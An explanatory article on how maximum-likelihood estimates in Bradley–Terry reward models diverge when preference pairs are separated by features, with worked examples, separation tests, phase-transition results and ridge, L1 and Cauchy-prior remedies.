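# Divergence of maximum likelihood in reward models when features separate all preferences

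## Reward models as conditional logistic regression

A reward model is a function that scores the output of a language model. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The data are pairs of outputs in which a person, or another AI system, preferred one to the other. For some datasets, no finite choice of parameters is best. If some weighting of the model's features ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up those weights always makes the data more probable, so training pushes the reward gap within each pair towards infinity. Statisticians call such data separated, and have long known the phenomenon from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A linear reward model is a particular kind of logistic regression.

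Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual training in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning, sampling outputs and rating each one with the reward model. Because the reward model can be wrong, optimising the policy strongly enough against it may raise the learned reward while the true objective falls, which is called overoptimisation.

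### From a preference to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, an output y⁺ that an annotator chose and an output y⁻ that the annotator rejected. People often find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. So the data come as choices, although reinforcement learning needs numbers. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that the probability of choosing y over y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

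P(y over y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, and dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y) turns the first form into the second. The probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and a little over 99% at a gap of 5, but it stays below 100% for any finite gap.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the original version, each player has a positive strength π, and player i beats player j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The reward above is the logarithm of π.

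*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. In this interpretation, every output has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the output with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The randomness then comes from which annotator makes the comparison. The spread of the annotators' biases sets the unit for reward gaps, so a reward model with enormous gaps implies that annotators almost never disagree.

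Chess players meet many opponents, and so do the language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models there and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward-model data, by contrast, an output typically appears in one comparison only. A separate score for each output would get nowhere: an output that won its single comparison could take any score, the higher the better, and a new output would have no score at all. The remedy, which Sun and colleagues credit to Springall (1973), is to make the score a linear function of features:

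r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

The vector φ(x, y) contains the features of output y in context x, and the weights w are the same for all pairs. A feature can be as simple as length. In a language-model reward model, φ is normally the final hidden state, which is the network's internal representation of the text at the last token, and a small linear layer converts it to a score. For now, φ is fixed and only w is fitted.

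For pair i, write dᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) for the feature difference. The reward gap, or margin, is w·dᵢ, and the model gives the observed choice the probability σ(w·dᵢ). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign, so that a better fit gives a smaller number, yields the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(w) = −Σ log σ(w·dᵢ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ))

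Both forms appear in the literature on reward models, as Lambert notes, and they are the same function. Each term falls as its margin grows, and approaches zero without reaching it. The gradient is

∇L(w) = −Σ (1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢ

A step of gradient descent therefore moves w along a weighted sum of the feature differences. The weight on each pair, 1 − σ(w·dᵢ), is the probability the model gives to the opposite of the annotator's choice. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this weight the prediction error and shows that, at the linear layer, the size of a pair's gradient equals the prediction error times the length of dᵢ. In the paper's experiments, gradients grew with the distance between the two representations even among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the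 weakest updates.

The prediction error is the factor that matters for divergence. It shrinks as the margin grows but is never zero at finite weights, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still pushes w in the direction of its own d.

### Why the likelihood is conditional

Some prompts are easy, and nearly any answer to them will do. One might want to allow for that by modelling the chance that an output is acceptable, judged on its own, as σ(α(x) + w·φ(x, y)), with an unknown term α(x) for each prompt. Take two outputs to the same prompt, with features φ₁ and φ₂, and treat their acceptability as independent. The probability that the first is acceptable and the second is not equals

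exp(α + w·φ₁) / [(1 + exp(α + w·φ₁))(1 + exp(α + w·φ₂))]

The opposite outcome has the same denominator, with φ₂ in place of φ₁ in the numerator. Now suppose that exactly one of the two is acceptable. The probability that it is the first becomes

exp(α + w·φ₁) / [exp(α + w·φ₁) + exp(α + w·φ₂)] = σ(w·(φ₁ − φ₂))

The common factor exp α cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry probability. This is a conditional likelihood: the probability that a particular output won, given the two outputs in the pair and the fact that one of them won. The prompt term α can be arbitrarily large or vary irregularly across prompts without affecting this probability.

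Epidemiologists use the same technique in matched case–control studies, which closely parallel reward modelling. Investigators pair each patient (the case) with a healthy person of similar age and circumstances (the control) and compare their past exposures.

| Matched case–control study | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Matched pair | Two outputs to one prompt |
| Case | Preferred output |
| Control | Rejected output |
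| Exposures | Features φ(x, y) |
| Constant for the matched pair | Prompt term α(x) |
| Log odds ratios | Weights w |

Breslow and Day (1980) show that with one control per case, the conditional likelihood reduces to that of an ordinary logistic regression (*Statistical Methods in Cancer Research Volume I*, chapter *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*). Each case-control pair is one observation, the regressors are the differences between case and control, the intercept is fixed at zero, and every outcome is positive. This regression has the loss L(w) given above.

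Every label in this regression is positive only because of how the outputs in each pair are ordered, which is a convention. Swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of both d and the label, and leaves the pair's contribution to the likelihood unchanged. The regression can still learn from the directions of the differences. The constant must be fixed at zero, because a fit with a free constant could ignore the features and bring the probability of every positive label arbitrarily close to 1 by raising the constant.

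The documentation for the statistics package SAS applies this method to 63 matched pairs from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer. It subtracts the control's values from the case's, gives every pair the same label, and fits without an intercept. In 13 pairs only the cancer patient had gall-bladder disease, and in 5 only the control did. With gall-bladder disease as the only feature, the estimated odds ratio is therefore 13/5 = 2.6, and the weight is log 2.6, or about 0.96. The remaining 45 pairs have d = 0, so each adds log 2 to the loss whatever the weight.

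Estimating the constants instead of cancelling them would bias the estimate of w. The IARC chapter shows that, for matched pairs with one yes-or-no exposure, an unconditional fit with a separate constant for every pair returns the square of the correct odds ratio, so a true ratio of 2 tends to come out as 4. The estimate of w doubles because w is a log odds ratio. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this bias because it contains no prompt terms to estimate.

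### Non-uniqueness and non-existence

The cancellation also means that preference data never determine a unique reward. If r(x, y) fits the pairs, then r(x, y) + f(x) fits them equally well for any function f of the prompt, since f(x) drops out of every margin. In the linear model, a feature that depends only on the prompt has a difference of zero in every pair, so its weight can take any value without changing the fit.

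Matched studies also cannot estimate the effects of the variables the investigators matched on, though they can estimate the effect of a product of a matching variable and an exposure. In the cancer data, Breslow and Day could not estimate the effect of age, but they could estimate how the effect of gall-bladder disease changed with age. The odds ratio was 7 for women under 70 and 1.5 for older women. Similarly, the feature "the prompt asks for code" drops out of a reward model, but "the prompt asks for code and the answer contains a working program" does not.

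*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that non-uniqueness can be a problem for direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model itself to the pairs and treats it as an implicit reward model. According to the paper, the loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has the required linear relation to the true reward. For a separate reward model that compares outputs to the same prompt, prompt-dependent shifts are harmless. A convention can remove them, such as setting the average reward to zero over a fixed set of outputs to each prompt.

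A convention that fixes the shift does not prevent divergence. A shift leaves every margin, and so the loss, unchanged. When separation makes the estimate diverge, the margins grow and the loss keeps falling, so no finite estimate minimizes it. If the patient had been the one with gall-bladder disease in all 18 of the pairs that differed, the odds ratio would have been 18 to 0, and no finite weight would have been large enough. For the original model with one strength per player, Hamilton and colleagues quote a condition from Ford (1957) that rules this out.

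### One hundred pairs

A small invented dataset is enough to make maximum likelihood diverge. Suppose each answer has two features, correctness and length, and the true reward is correctness times a finite positive weight. Let d be the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's, in units that make each nonzero difference equal to 1. In 99 pairs, the answers are equally long and the annotator prefers the more correct one, so d = (1, 0). In the remaining pair, the answers are equally correct, so under the true reward each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The annotator has to pick one and picks the longer, so d = (0, 1).

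This dataset is not unusual. If the true weight on correctness is 5, an annotator picks the more correct answer with probability 0.993, and all 99 choices go that way with probability about 51%. The outcome of the coin toss matters little, because if the shorter answer had won, the last difference would have been (0, −1), and the weights (1, −1) would separate the preferences as (1, 1) does here.

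With w = (w₁, w₂), the loss is

L(w) = 99 log(1 + exp(−w₁)) + log(1 + exp(−w₂))

At w = (1, 1), the margin is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 in each of the 99 pairs and 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 in the last. All 100 margins are positive, so these weights rank every pair correctly, including the coin toss. Doubling the weights repeatedly gives the following values.

| Weights w | Probability given to each observed choice | Loss L(w) |
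|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 69.3 |
| (1, 1) | 73.1% | 31.3 |
| (2, 2) | 88.1% | 12.7 |
| (4, 4) | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| (8, 8) | 99.97% | 0.03 |

At w = (8, 8), the model assigns the same probability to an annotator choosing the longer of two equally correct answers as to an annotator choosing the more correct of two equally long ones. Doubling w would still lower the loss, because every margin m is positive, so doubling w makes every margin larger, and log(1 + exp(−m)) decreases as m grows. The same is true at every point the weights reach on this line.

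## 1957 to 2004: when a finite estimate exists

No finite weights minimise the loss on these hundred pairs. Ford (1957) worked out when this happens in the original Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has its own free strength π. The likelihood has exactly one finite maximum, apart from the arbitrary common scale of the strengths, if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

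Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a short argument for why a finite estimate can fail to exist. Suppose group A won every comparison against group B, and the strength of every item in A is doubled. Comparisons within a group keep their probabilities, because both strengths change by the same factor. In a comparison between the groups, the probability of the observed win rises from πₐ/(πₐ + π_b) to 2πₐ/(2πₐ + π_b). The likelihood therefore rises from any starting strengths, so no strengths maximise it. If the two groups were never compared, the doubling leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data can't determine how strong one group is relative to the other.

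Group A can be a single undefeated item. If a player wins all three games against opponents with a reward of 0, the model gives those results a probability of σ(r)³, where r is the player's own reward. This probability is 12.5% at r = 0, 95% at r = 4 and 99.9% at r = 8. It keeps rising with r, so no finite estimate exists unless the player loses a game, however many more games the opponents play among themselves.

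The condition is also sufficient. If m items are sorted by reward and the best and worst differ by R, then some pair of neighbours differs by at least R/(m − 1). By Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten some item above it, and the model gives this upset a probability of at most σ(−R/(m − 1)). As R grows, this probability and the likelihood of the whole dataset both fall to zero, so the rewards that maximize the likelihood lie within a finite range.

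A league can fail the test even if every team has both won and lost. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe four teams, a, b, c and d. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only other game. Neither c nor d has beaten a or b, so the estimated gap in strength between the two pairs goes to infinity. Maximum likelihood gives b a 50% chance against a and certain victory over d, a team b has never played.

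Ford's condition has an equivalent form that is easier to check. If an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path of arrows from every item to every other. In the four-team league, no path leads from c to a, so the condition fails there. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition is necessary and sufficient whether one fixes the scale by making the strengths add up to 1 or by putting a suitable linear constraint on their logarithms.

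Reward-model data would fail this condition if every output had a free score. With shared features, widening the score gap in one pair also affects other pairs, so the condition must be stated in terms of the feature differences dᵢ.

### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

Albert and Anderson (1984) gave the corresponding condition for logistic regression, and their classification applies directly to a linear reward model:

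- **Complete separation**: some weight vector gives every pair a strictly positive margin.
- **Quasi-complete separation**: no weight vector does that, but some weight vector gives at least one pair a positive margin and no pair a negative one. The remaining pairs have margins of zero.
- **Overlap**: any weight vector that gives some pair a positive margin gives another a negative one.

A finite estimate exists only under overlap. To see why it cannot exist otherwise, let v be a weight vector with v·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair and v·dᵢ > 0 for at least one. Then for any weights w and any t > 0,

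L(w + tv) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ − t v·dᵢ)) < L(w)

Moving w along v leaves the loss terms with v·dᵢ = 0 unchanged and lowers all the others, so no w is a minimum. The proof requires only that at least one margin v·dᵢ be positive, so it covers both complete and quasi-complete separation.

Under overlap, the loss eventually rises in every direction that affects the fit. If we leave aside changes that alter no margin, such as a change in the weight of a prompt-only feature, every weight vector of length 1 gives at least one pair a negative margin. These vectors form a closed and bounded set, so there is some c > 0 such that the worst margin is always −c or lower. A vector of length R then gives some pair a margin of −cR or lower, and that pair alone adds more than cR to the loss. Zero weights give a loss of n log 2 for n pairs, so any vector longer than (n log 2)/c has a higher loss than zero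 weights, and the minimum lies at a finite distance.

Small changes to the running example produce all three configurations. In the table, d = (−1, 0) means the annotator preferred the less correct of two equally long answers, and d = (0, −1) means the annotator preferred the shorter of two equally correct answers.

| Pairs | Configuration | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Lowest loss, or its limit |
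|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 × (1, 0), 1 × (0, 1) | Complete separation | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| 99 × (1, 0), 1 × (0, 1), 1 × (0, −1) | Quasi-complete separation | ∞ | 0 | 1.39 |
| 98 × (1, 0), 1 × (−1, 0), 1 × (0, 1) | Quasi-complete separation | 4.58 | ∞ | 5.59 |
| 98 × (1, 0), 1 × (−1, 0), 1 × (0, 1), 1 × (0, −1) | Overlap | 4.58 | 0 | 6.98 |

The third row is the most troubling for a reward model. Of the 99 annotators who compared answers on correctness, 98 chose the more correct one and one made a mistake, so the estimated weight on correctness is finite, at log 98, or about 4.58. This is close to the true value of 5 assumed earlier. The weight on length still diverges, although it depends on a single comparison whose outcome was effectively random. In the limit, the fitted model therefore prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one with certainty.

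The running example also shows why the definition of quasi-complete separation has to exclude complete separation. The weights (1, 1) make all 100 margins positive, so the data are completely separated. But the weights (1, 0) give 99 pairs a positive margin and the last pair a margin of zero, so without the exclusion the same data would also count as quasi-completely separated.

In the quasi-complete case, the loss approaches a floor above zero. Let v be a direction that gives a positive margin to as many pairs as possible without giving any pair a negative one. Moving along v drives the loss on those pairs toward zero and leaves the loss on the other pairs unchanged. The other pairs must overlap. If some u gave one of them a positive margin and none of them a negative one, then u plus a large multiple of v would give more pairs a positive margin than v does, which contradicts the choice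 of v. So the other pairs have a best fit at finite weights, and its loss is the floor for the whole dataset. Under any weights, at least one of these pairs has a margin of zero or less, so the likelihood of the dataset cannot exceed one half.

If all 18 informative pairs in the matched cancer study had differed in the same direction, the 45 pairs with d = 0 would have made the separation quasi-complete. The loss would have approached 45 log 2, about 31.2, as the weight went to infinity. A loss well above zero is therefore not evidence that the estimate is finite.

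The margins on the overlapping pairs remain finite, but every individual weight can still diverge. Suppose the overlapping pairs have d = (1, −1) and d = (−1, 1), while all the others have d = (1, 1). Both weights then diverge together, but their difference stays finite, at zero.

### Sorting the comparisons in a Bradley–Terry model

Butler and Whelan apply this theory to Bradley–Terry models with one strength per team. Each d then has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere, and the arrows between teams contain all the information needed. Their procedure finds every pair of teams connected by a path of arrows, in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of teams. If paths run both ways between two teams, the estimated probability of either winning is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, the estimate is 1 for the team at its start. If no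 path runs either way, the teams have not met and any probability fits equally well.

The procedure then removes the games with an estimated probability of 1 and fits the rest by the usual methods, which now converge. Butler and Whelan recommend doing this before any iterative fitting, because when such a method reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because the estimate does not exist. To rank teams with infinite gaps between them, they average each team's estimated chances of beating each other team, counting undetermined chances as one half. In the four-team league, a and b each score 0.833, and c and d each score 0.167.

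Adding a parameter can turn quasi-complete separation into complete separation. Butler and Whelan refit the same five games with a home advantage, assuming that the home team won each of the four games within the two halves of the league and that a beat c away. If a and b have a log strength of 2, c and d have 0, and the home side gets a bonus of 1, all five margins equal 1. The upper limit of the likelihood therefore rises from 1/16 to 1. The same extension covers taste tests in which judges favour whatever they try first.

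In reward models too, adding a feature never removes a separating weight vector, because the new feature can be given a weight of zero, but it may create one. When features link the scores of many items, however, paths of arrows are no longer enough to determine whether a finite estimate exists. Even with a single home advantage parameter, Butler and Whelan have to repeat their search until it finds no new relations between teams.

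### Detecting separation

A linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, settles the question for any set of features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, use one that takes the following form for preference pairs:

maximise Σ w·dᵢ subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and −1 ≤ wₖ ≤ 1 for every feature k

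Zero weights always satisfy the constraints and give a total of 0. The data are separated, completely or quasi-completely, exactly when the maximum is positive. The weights need bounds because scaling up a separating vector would otherwise increase the total without limit. For the running example, the programme maximises 99w₁ + w₂ with both weights between 0 and 1, and returns (1, 1) with a total of 100.

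A variant also distinguishes the two kinds of separation. It leaves w unbounded, gives each pair a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 that may not exceed the pair's margin, and maximises the sum of the scores. Scaling up w raises every positive margin to at least 1, so the maximum equals the number of pairs that can have a positive margin while no pair has a negative one. The maximum is 100, 99, 1 and 0 for the four datasets in the table. A maximum equal to the total number of pairs indicates complete separation, and 0 indicates overlap.

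Without such a test, one has to detect separation from how the fit behaves. According to SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, as the iterations continue, the log-likelihood approaches zero under complete separation and a nonzero constant under quasi-complete separation. In both cases the dispersion matrix, which holds the estimated variances and covariances of the weights, grows without bound.

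The standard errors grow even faster than the weights. They depend on the curvature of the loss, and the loss flattens as margins increase. In the running example, the standard error of the weight on length is

1/√[σ(w₂)(1 − σ(w₂))] = exp(w₂/2) + exp(−w₂/2)

This standard error is 7.5 at w = (4, 4) and 55 at w = (8, 8). The standard error for correctness is smaller by a factor of √99, so it is about 5.5 at (8, 8). A weight of 8 with a standard error of 55 shows that the data hardly constrain the weight from above. Any value the software prints depends on when the iterations stopped.

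SAS's logistic regression procedure looks for these symptoms automatically. If the fit has not converged after eight iterations, the procedure checks whether it predicts every response correctly and, if so, reports complete separation. Otherwise, it reports quasi-complete separation if some observation has a very high fitted probability (0.95) and some variance in the dispersion matrix exceeds 5,000 with standardised variables. SAS describes the quasi-complete check as less foolproof. The procedure does not check whether a finite estimate exists for conditional logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The remedies SAS suggests include Firth's penalised likelihood.

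Developers of reward models seldom look at standard errors and often stop training after a fixed number of steps, so separation produces no warning. The weights are finite because training ended, and longer training would have made them larger.

### How likely separation is

Candès and Sur complain that the classification replaces the abstract question of whether an estimate exists with another abstract question, whether a separating vector exists. It can't be used to work out in advance how much data to collect. For the model with one strength per item, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives a condition under which Ford's test will probably succeed. Most earlier theory assumed that every item's chance of winning stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Bong and Rinaldo drop that assumption because the best players in a large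 online game beat the worst almost every time.

Their condition uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve around the true strengths. If one item beats another with probability q, each comparison between them contributes in proportion to q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 when q is 99%, so about 25 of these lopsided comparisons provide as much information as one even match. Let λ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, averaged over n comparisons. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to all the rewards leaves every win probability the same.) λ is small when only a few comparisons, or only lopsided ones, connect some group of items to the rest. Bong and Rinaldo prove that if λ is at least 2 log(m)/n for m items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m, which is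 20% for 100 items. If all pairs of items meet equally often and the best item's odds against the worst grow more slowly than m/log m, the result implies that a finite estimate almost certainly exists in large tournaments.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) has a cruder bound that makes the cost of near-certain outcomes easy to calculate. Assume that the comparisons connect all m items, that any two items compared at all meet at least L times, and that the strongest item is κ times as strong as the weakest. The probability that a finite estimate exists is then at least

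1 − m(m − 1)[κ/(1 + κ)]ᴸ

The bound comes from the chance that some pair of items has results in only one direction. With ten items and κ = 3, 32 meetings per pair are enough to guarantee a finite estimate with probability 99%. With κ = 99, it takes 906. Requiring results in both directions for every pair is stricter than Ford's condition, which also allows two items to be linked through others. In both results, a finite estimate depends on upsets, which are rare when comparisons are lopsided.

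For models with features, the oldest result on when a finite estimate exists covers labels that carry no information, as if an annotator tossed a coin for each of n pairs. Let p be the number of features. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible sets of choices some weight vector fits perfectly. He assumed general position, meaning that any p or fewer of the feature differences are linearly independent. He published the result in a journal in 1965.

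Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(n, p) be the number of sets of choices that can be fitted perfectly, and add a new pair with difference d. Each of the C(n, p) sets extends in at least one way, because a separating vector ranks the new pair one way or the other. It extends in both ways if some separating vector gives the new pair a margin of exactly zero, since a tiny tilt of that vector then produces either ranking. Vectors with w·d = 0 have one dimension fewer to vary in, so there are C(n, p − 1) such sets. Hence

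C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1)

and, starting from one pair with two possible choices,

C(n, p) = 2 Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, p − 1

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability of complete separation, which equals the probability of at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With n = 2p pairs this is exactly one half, by the symmetry between heads and tails. With n ≤ p pairs it is 1. This also follows from linear algebra, because if the differences dᵢ are linearly independent, the equations w·dᵢ = 1 have a solution whatever the annotator chose.

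A reward model that trains only a linear layer on a frozen hidden state with p = 4,096 dimensions can always separate up to 4,096 pairs in general position, even if every label is random. With random labels, the probability of separation is still about 98% at 8,000 pairs, but it falls to 50% at 8,192 and about 1% at 8,400. The drop is abrupt because, as Cover shows, the largest separable number of pairs has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get p heads. That distribution has mean 2p and standard deviation √(2p), which is only about 90 here.

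A perfect fit at this size is weak evidence of how well a model will predict new pairs. Cover used the same count to find how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some vectors that separate the training data put it on one side and some on the other. For a separable set of 8,192 pairs labeled by coin toss in 4,096 dimensions, a new pair is ambiguous about 98% of the time.

Separation is more likely with real annotators than with random labels, because real annotators agree with the true reward more often than chance. The true weights therefore give most pairs a positive margin, and the other features only have to fit the pairs where the annotator disagreed with the true reward. If annotators never disagreed with it, the true weights would separate any number of pairs.

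Candès and Sur calculate the effect for normally distributed features. In terms of pairs, put the two outputs in random order and assume that the difference between their features is normal with mean zero. Correlations between features do not matter as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true margin across pairs, and let n and p grow with p/n fixed. The probability that a finite estimate exists tends to 0 if p/n is above a threshold h(γ), and to 1 if p/n is below it, where

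h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

Here V is the true margin of the chosen output over the rejected one, divided by γ, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. When the labels are uninformative, V is symmetric around zero, so the best t is 0 and the threshold is Cover's one half. As γ grows, V is almost always positive, so a large negative t brings the expectation, and therefore the threshold, towards zero. The next table gives numerical values of the formula for the 4,096-dimensional representation.

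| γ | Annotators choose the output with the higher true reward | Threshold h(γ) | Pairs needed for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.345 | about 11,900 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.185 | about 22,000 |

With 10,000 pairs, p/n is 0.41. At that ratio, random labels would almost certainly overlap, but labels that follow the true reward 78% of the time would almost certainly be separable, so better annotation in this range makes maximum likelihood diverge.

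Candès and Sur checked the threshold by simulation. For each combination of p/n and γ, they drew 50 datasets of 4,000 observations and tested each dataset with the linear programme. The share with a finite estimate fell abruptly at the predicted curve. The transition region is of order 1/√n wide, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) describes the transition as sharp at finite sizes. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models for binary outcomes and to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal.

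Hidden states need not follow any of these distributions, so the counts are only a guide for a real reward model. They are least reliable for features that rarely differ between the two outputs. The running example has 100 pairs and two features, or 50 pairs per feature. For that many pairs in general position with coin-toss labels, Cover's formula gives a probability of separation of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. But the example is separated, because 99 of its differences are identical, the labels on those pairs follow correctness, and length differs in only one pair. If every nonzero difference in some feature has the same sign, a weight of the appropriate sign on that feature alone separates the data at least quasi-completely, however many pairs there are.

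## 1993 onwards: penalties and priors that keep the weights finite

A charge for large weights gives maximum likelihood a finite answer even when the data are separated. The simplest charge is the ridge penalty, also known as weight decay or L2 regularisation, which adds half the squared length of w, times a constant λ > 0, to the loss:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This function always has exactly one minimum. Its value at w = 0 is n log 2, and the penalty alone exceeds that for any w longer than √(2n log 2/λ), so a minimum exists within that distance. If two different vectors tied for the lowest value, the function would be lower still at their midpoint, because L is convex and so is at most its average over the two vectors there, while the squared length is strictly below its average.

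At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the loss:

λw = Σ (1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢ

For the running example, this gives one equation per feature, λw₁ = 99/(1 + exp w₁) and λw₂ = 1/(1 + exp w₂). The solution (w₁, w₂) is about (3.35, 0.40) with λ = 1 and about (7.22, 3.36) with λ = 0.01. These values of λ assume that the loss is summed over the 100 pairs. If the software averages the loss instead, λ must be 100 times smaller to give the same weights.

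The penalty can also be read as a prior, a probability distribution for the weights before any data are seen. Suppose the weights are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives, up to a constant factor, the posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the data. The posterior's negative logarithm is the penalised loss plus a constant, so the ridge estimate is the posterior's mode, or highest point. Setting λ = 1 means assuming that weights are typically about 1 in size, while λ = 0.01 means assuming they are typically about 10.

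*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes regularised maximum likelihood as a standard way to fit rewards to human preferences, and includes the penalty to guarantee a solution. Each output has its own free reward. The paper shows that the gap between an output's actual average win rate and the fitted model's win rate for it is proportional to its fitted reward, so the model understates the wins of good outputs and the losses of bad ones. Because win rates balance out across all outputs, the fitted rewards sum to zero. The penalty therefore also fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward without changing the predicted preferences.

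### The ratio of the weights

Ridge shrinks the weight vector and also changes its direction. The weight on correctness is 8.4 times the weight on length at λ = 1, but only 2.15 times at λ = 0.01. Under a very strong penalty, all the prediction errors stay near one half, so w is roughly proportional to the sum of the feature differences, which is (99, 1). As the penalty weakens, the 99 correctness pairs reach high probabilities and each contributes little to the gradient, while the length pair still has a large error. The ratio therefore falls towards 1 as λ goes to zero.

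The ratio determines how the model ranks new answers. Suppose the model compares a correct answer with one that is one unit less correct but three units longer. With λ = 1, the correct answer's reward is higher by 3.35 − 3 × 0.40 = 2.15, which gives it a 90% chance of being preferred. With λ = 0.01, its reward is lower by 2.86, and the longer answer has a 95% chance of being preferred. Both fits rank all 100 training pairs correctly, so we can't use training accuracy to choose between them.

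### Feature units, the L1 penalty and weakly informative priors

Ridge penalizes every weight at the same rate, so the fit depends on the units of the features. If a developer measures length in units ten times smaller, the length difference goes from 1 to 10. A given margin then needs a weight only a tenth as large, which reduces its penalty by a factor of 100. With λ = 1, the margin on the length pair rises from 0.40 to 3.36.

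Standardising the features doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer divides each feature by the root mean square of its differences across the 100 pairs, which is 0.995 for correctness and 0.1 for length. With λ = 1, and after converting back to the original units, both weights satisfy w(1 + exp w) = 100, so both equal 3.36. A single comparison that could have gone either way now gives length the same weight that 99 agreements give correctness, because standardising weakened the penalty on length in proportion to how few pairs differ in length.

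The L1 penalty, λ Σ|wₖ|, uses the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. Its estimates are always finite, but they need not be unique. If two features have identical differences in every pair, any split of the weight between them gives the same penalty, whereas ridge divides the weight equally.

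L1 can also set a weight to exactly zero. At w₂ = 0, the loss on the length pair falls at a rate of one half per unit of weight, so any λ of one half or more keeps w₂ at zero. With λ = 1, the estimate is (log 98, 0), or about (4.58, 0). With λ = 0.01, it is about (9.20, 4.60). L1 also depends on units, but less than L2 does. Measuring length in units ten times smaller reduces the L1 penalty for a given margin by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for L2.

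Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, tried to make one prior suit most problems by first rescaling the inputs. They shift a yes-or-no input to have mean zero, keeping its two values one unit apart, and rescale any other input to a standard deviation of 0.5. They argue that on this scale a typical change in an input seldom moves the log odds by more than 5, enough to raise a probability from 1% to 50%. Their default is an independent Cauchy prior on each weight, centred at 0 with scale 2.5. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the normal, so it shrinks small weights while allowing an occasional large one. In the running example, with both differences left at 1, the posterior mode is about (5.83, 0.98).

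Their method worked on real separated data. In their sample from the 1964 American presidential election, no black respondent supported the Republican, Barry Goldwater, so the maximum likelihood coefficient for race was minus infinity. Cauchy, normal and Student-t priors all stabilised it and left the estimates for other elections almost unchanged. In a study of HIV patients, standard software returned a coefficient of −20.99 with a standard error of 889, while the Cauchy prior gave −6.74 with a standard error of 1.22.

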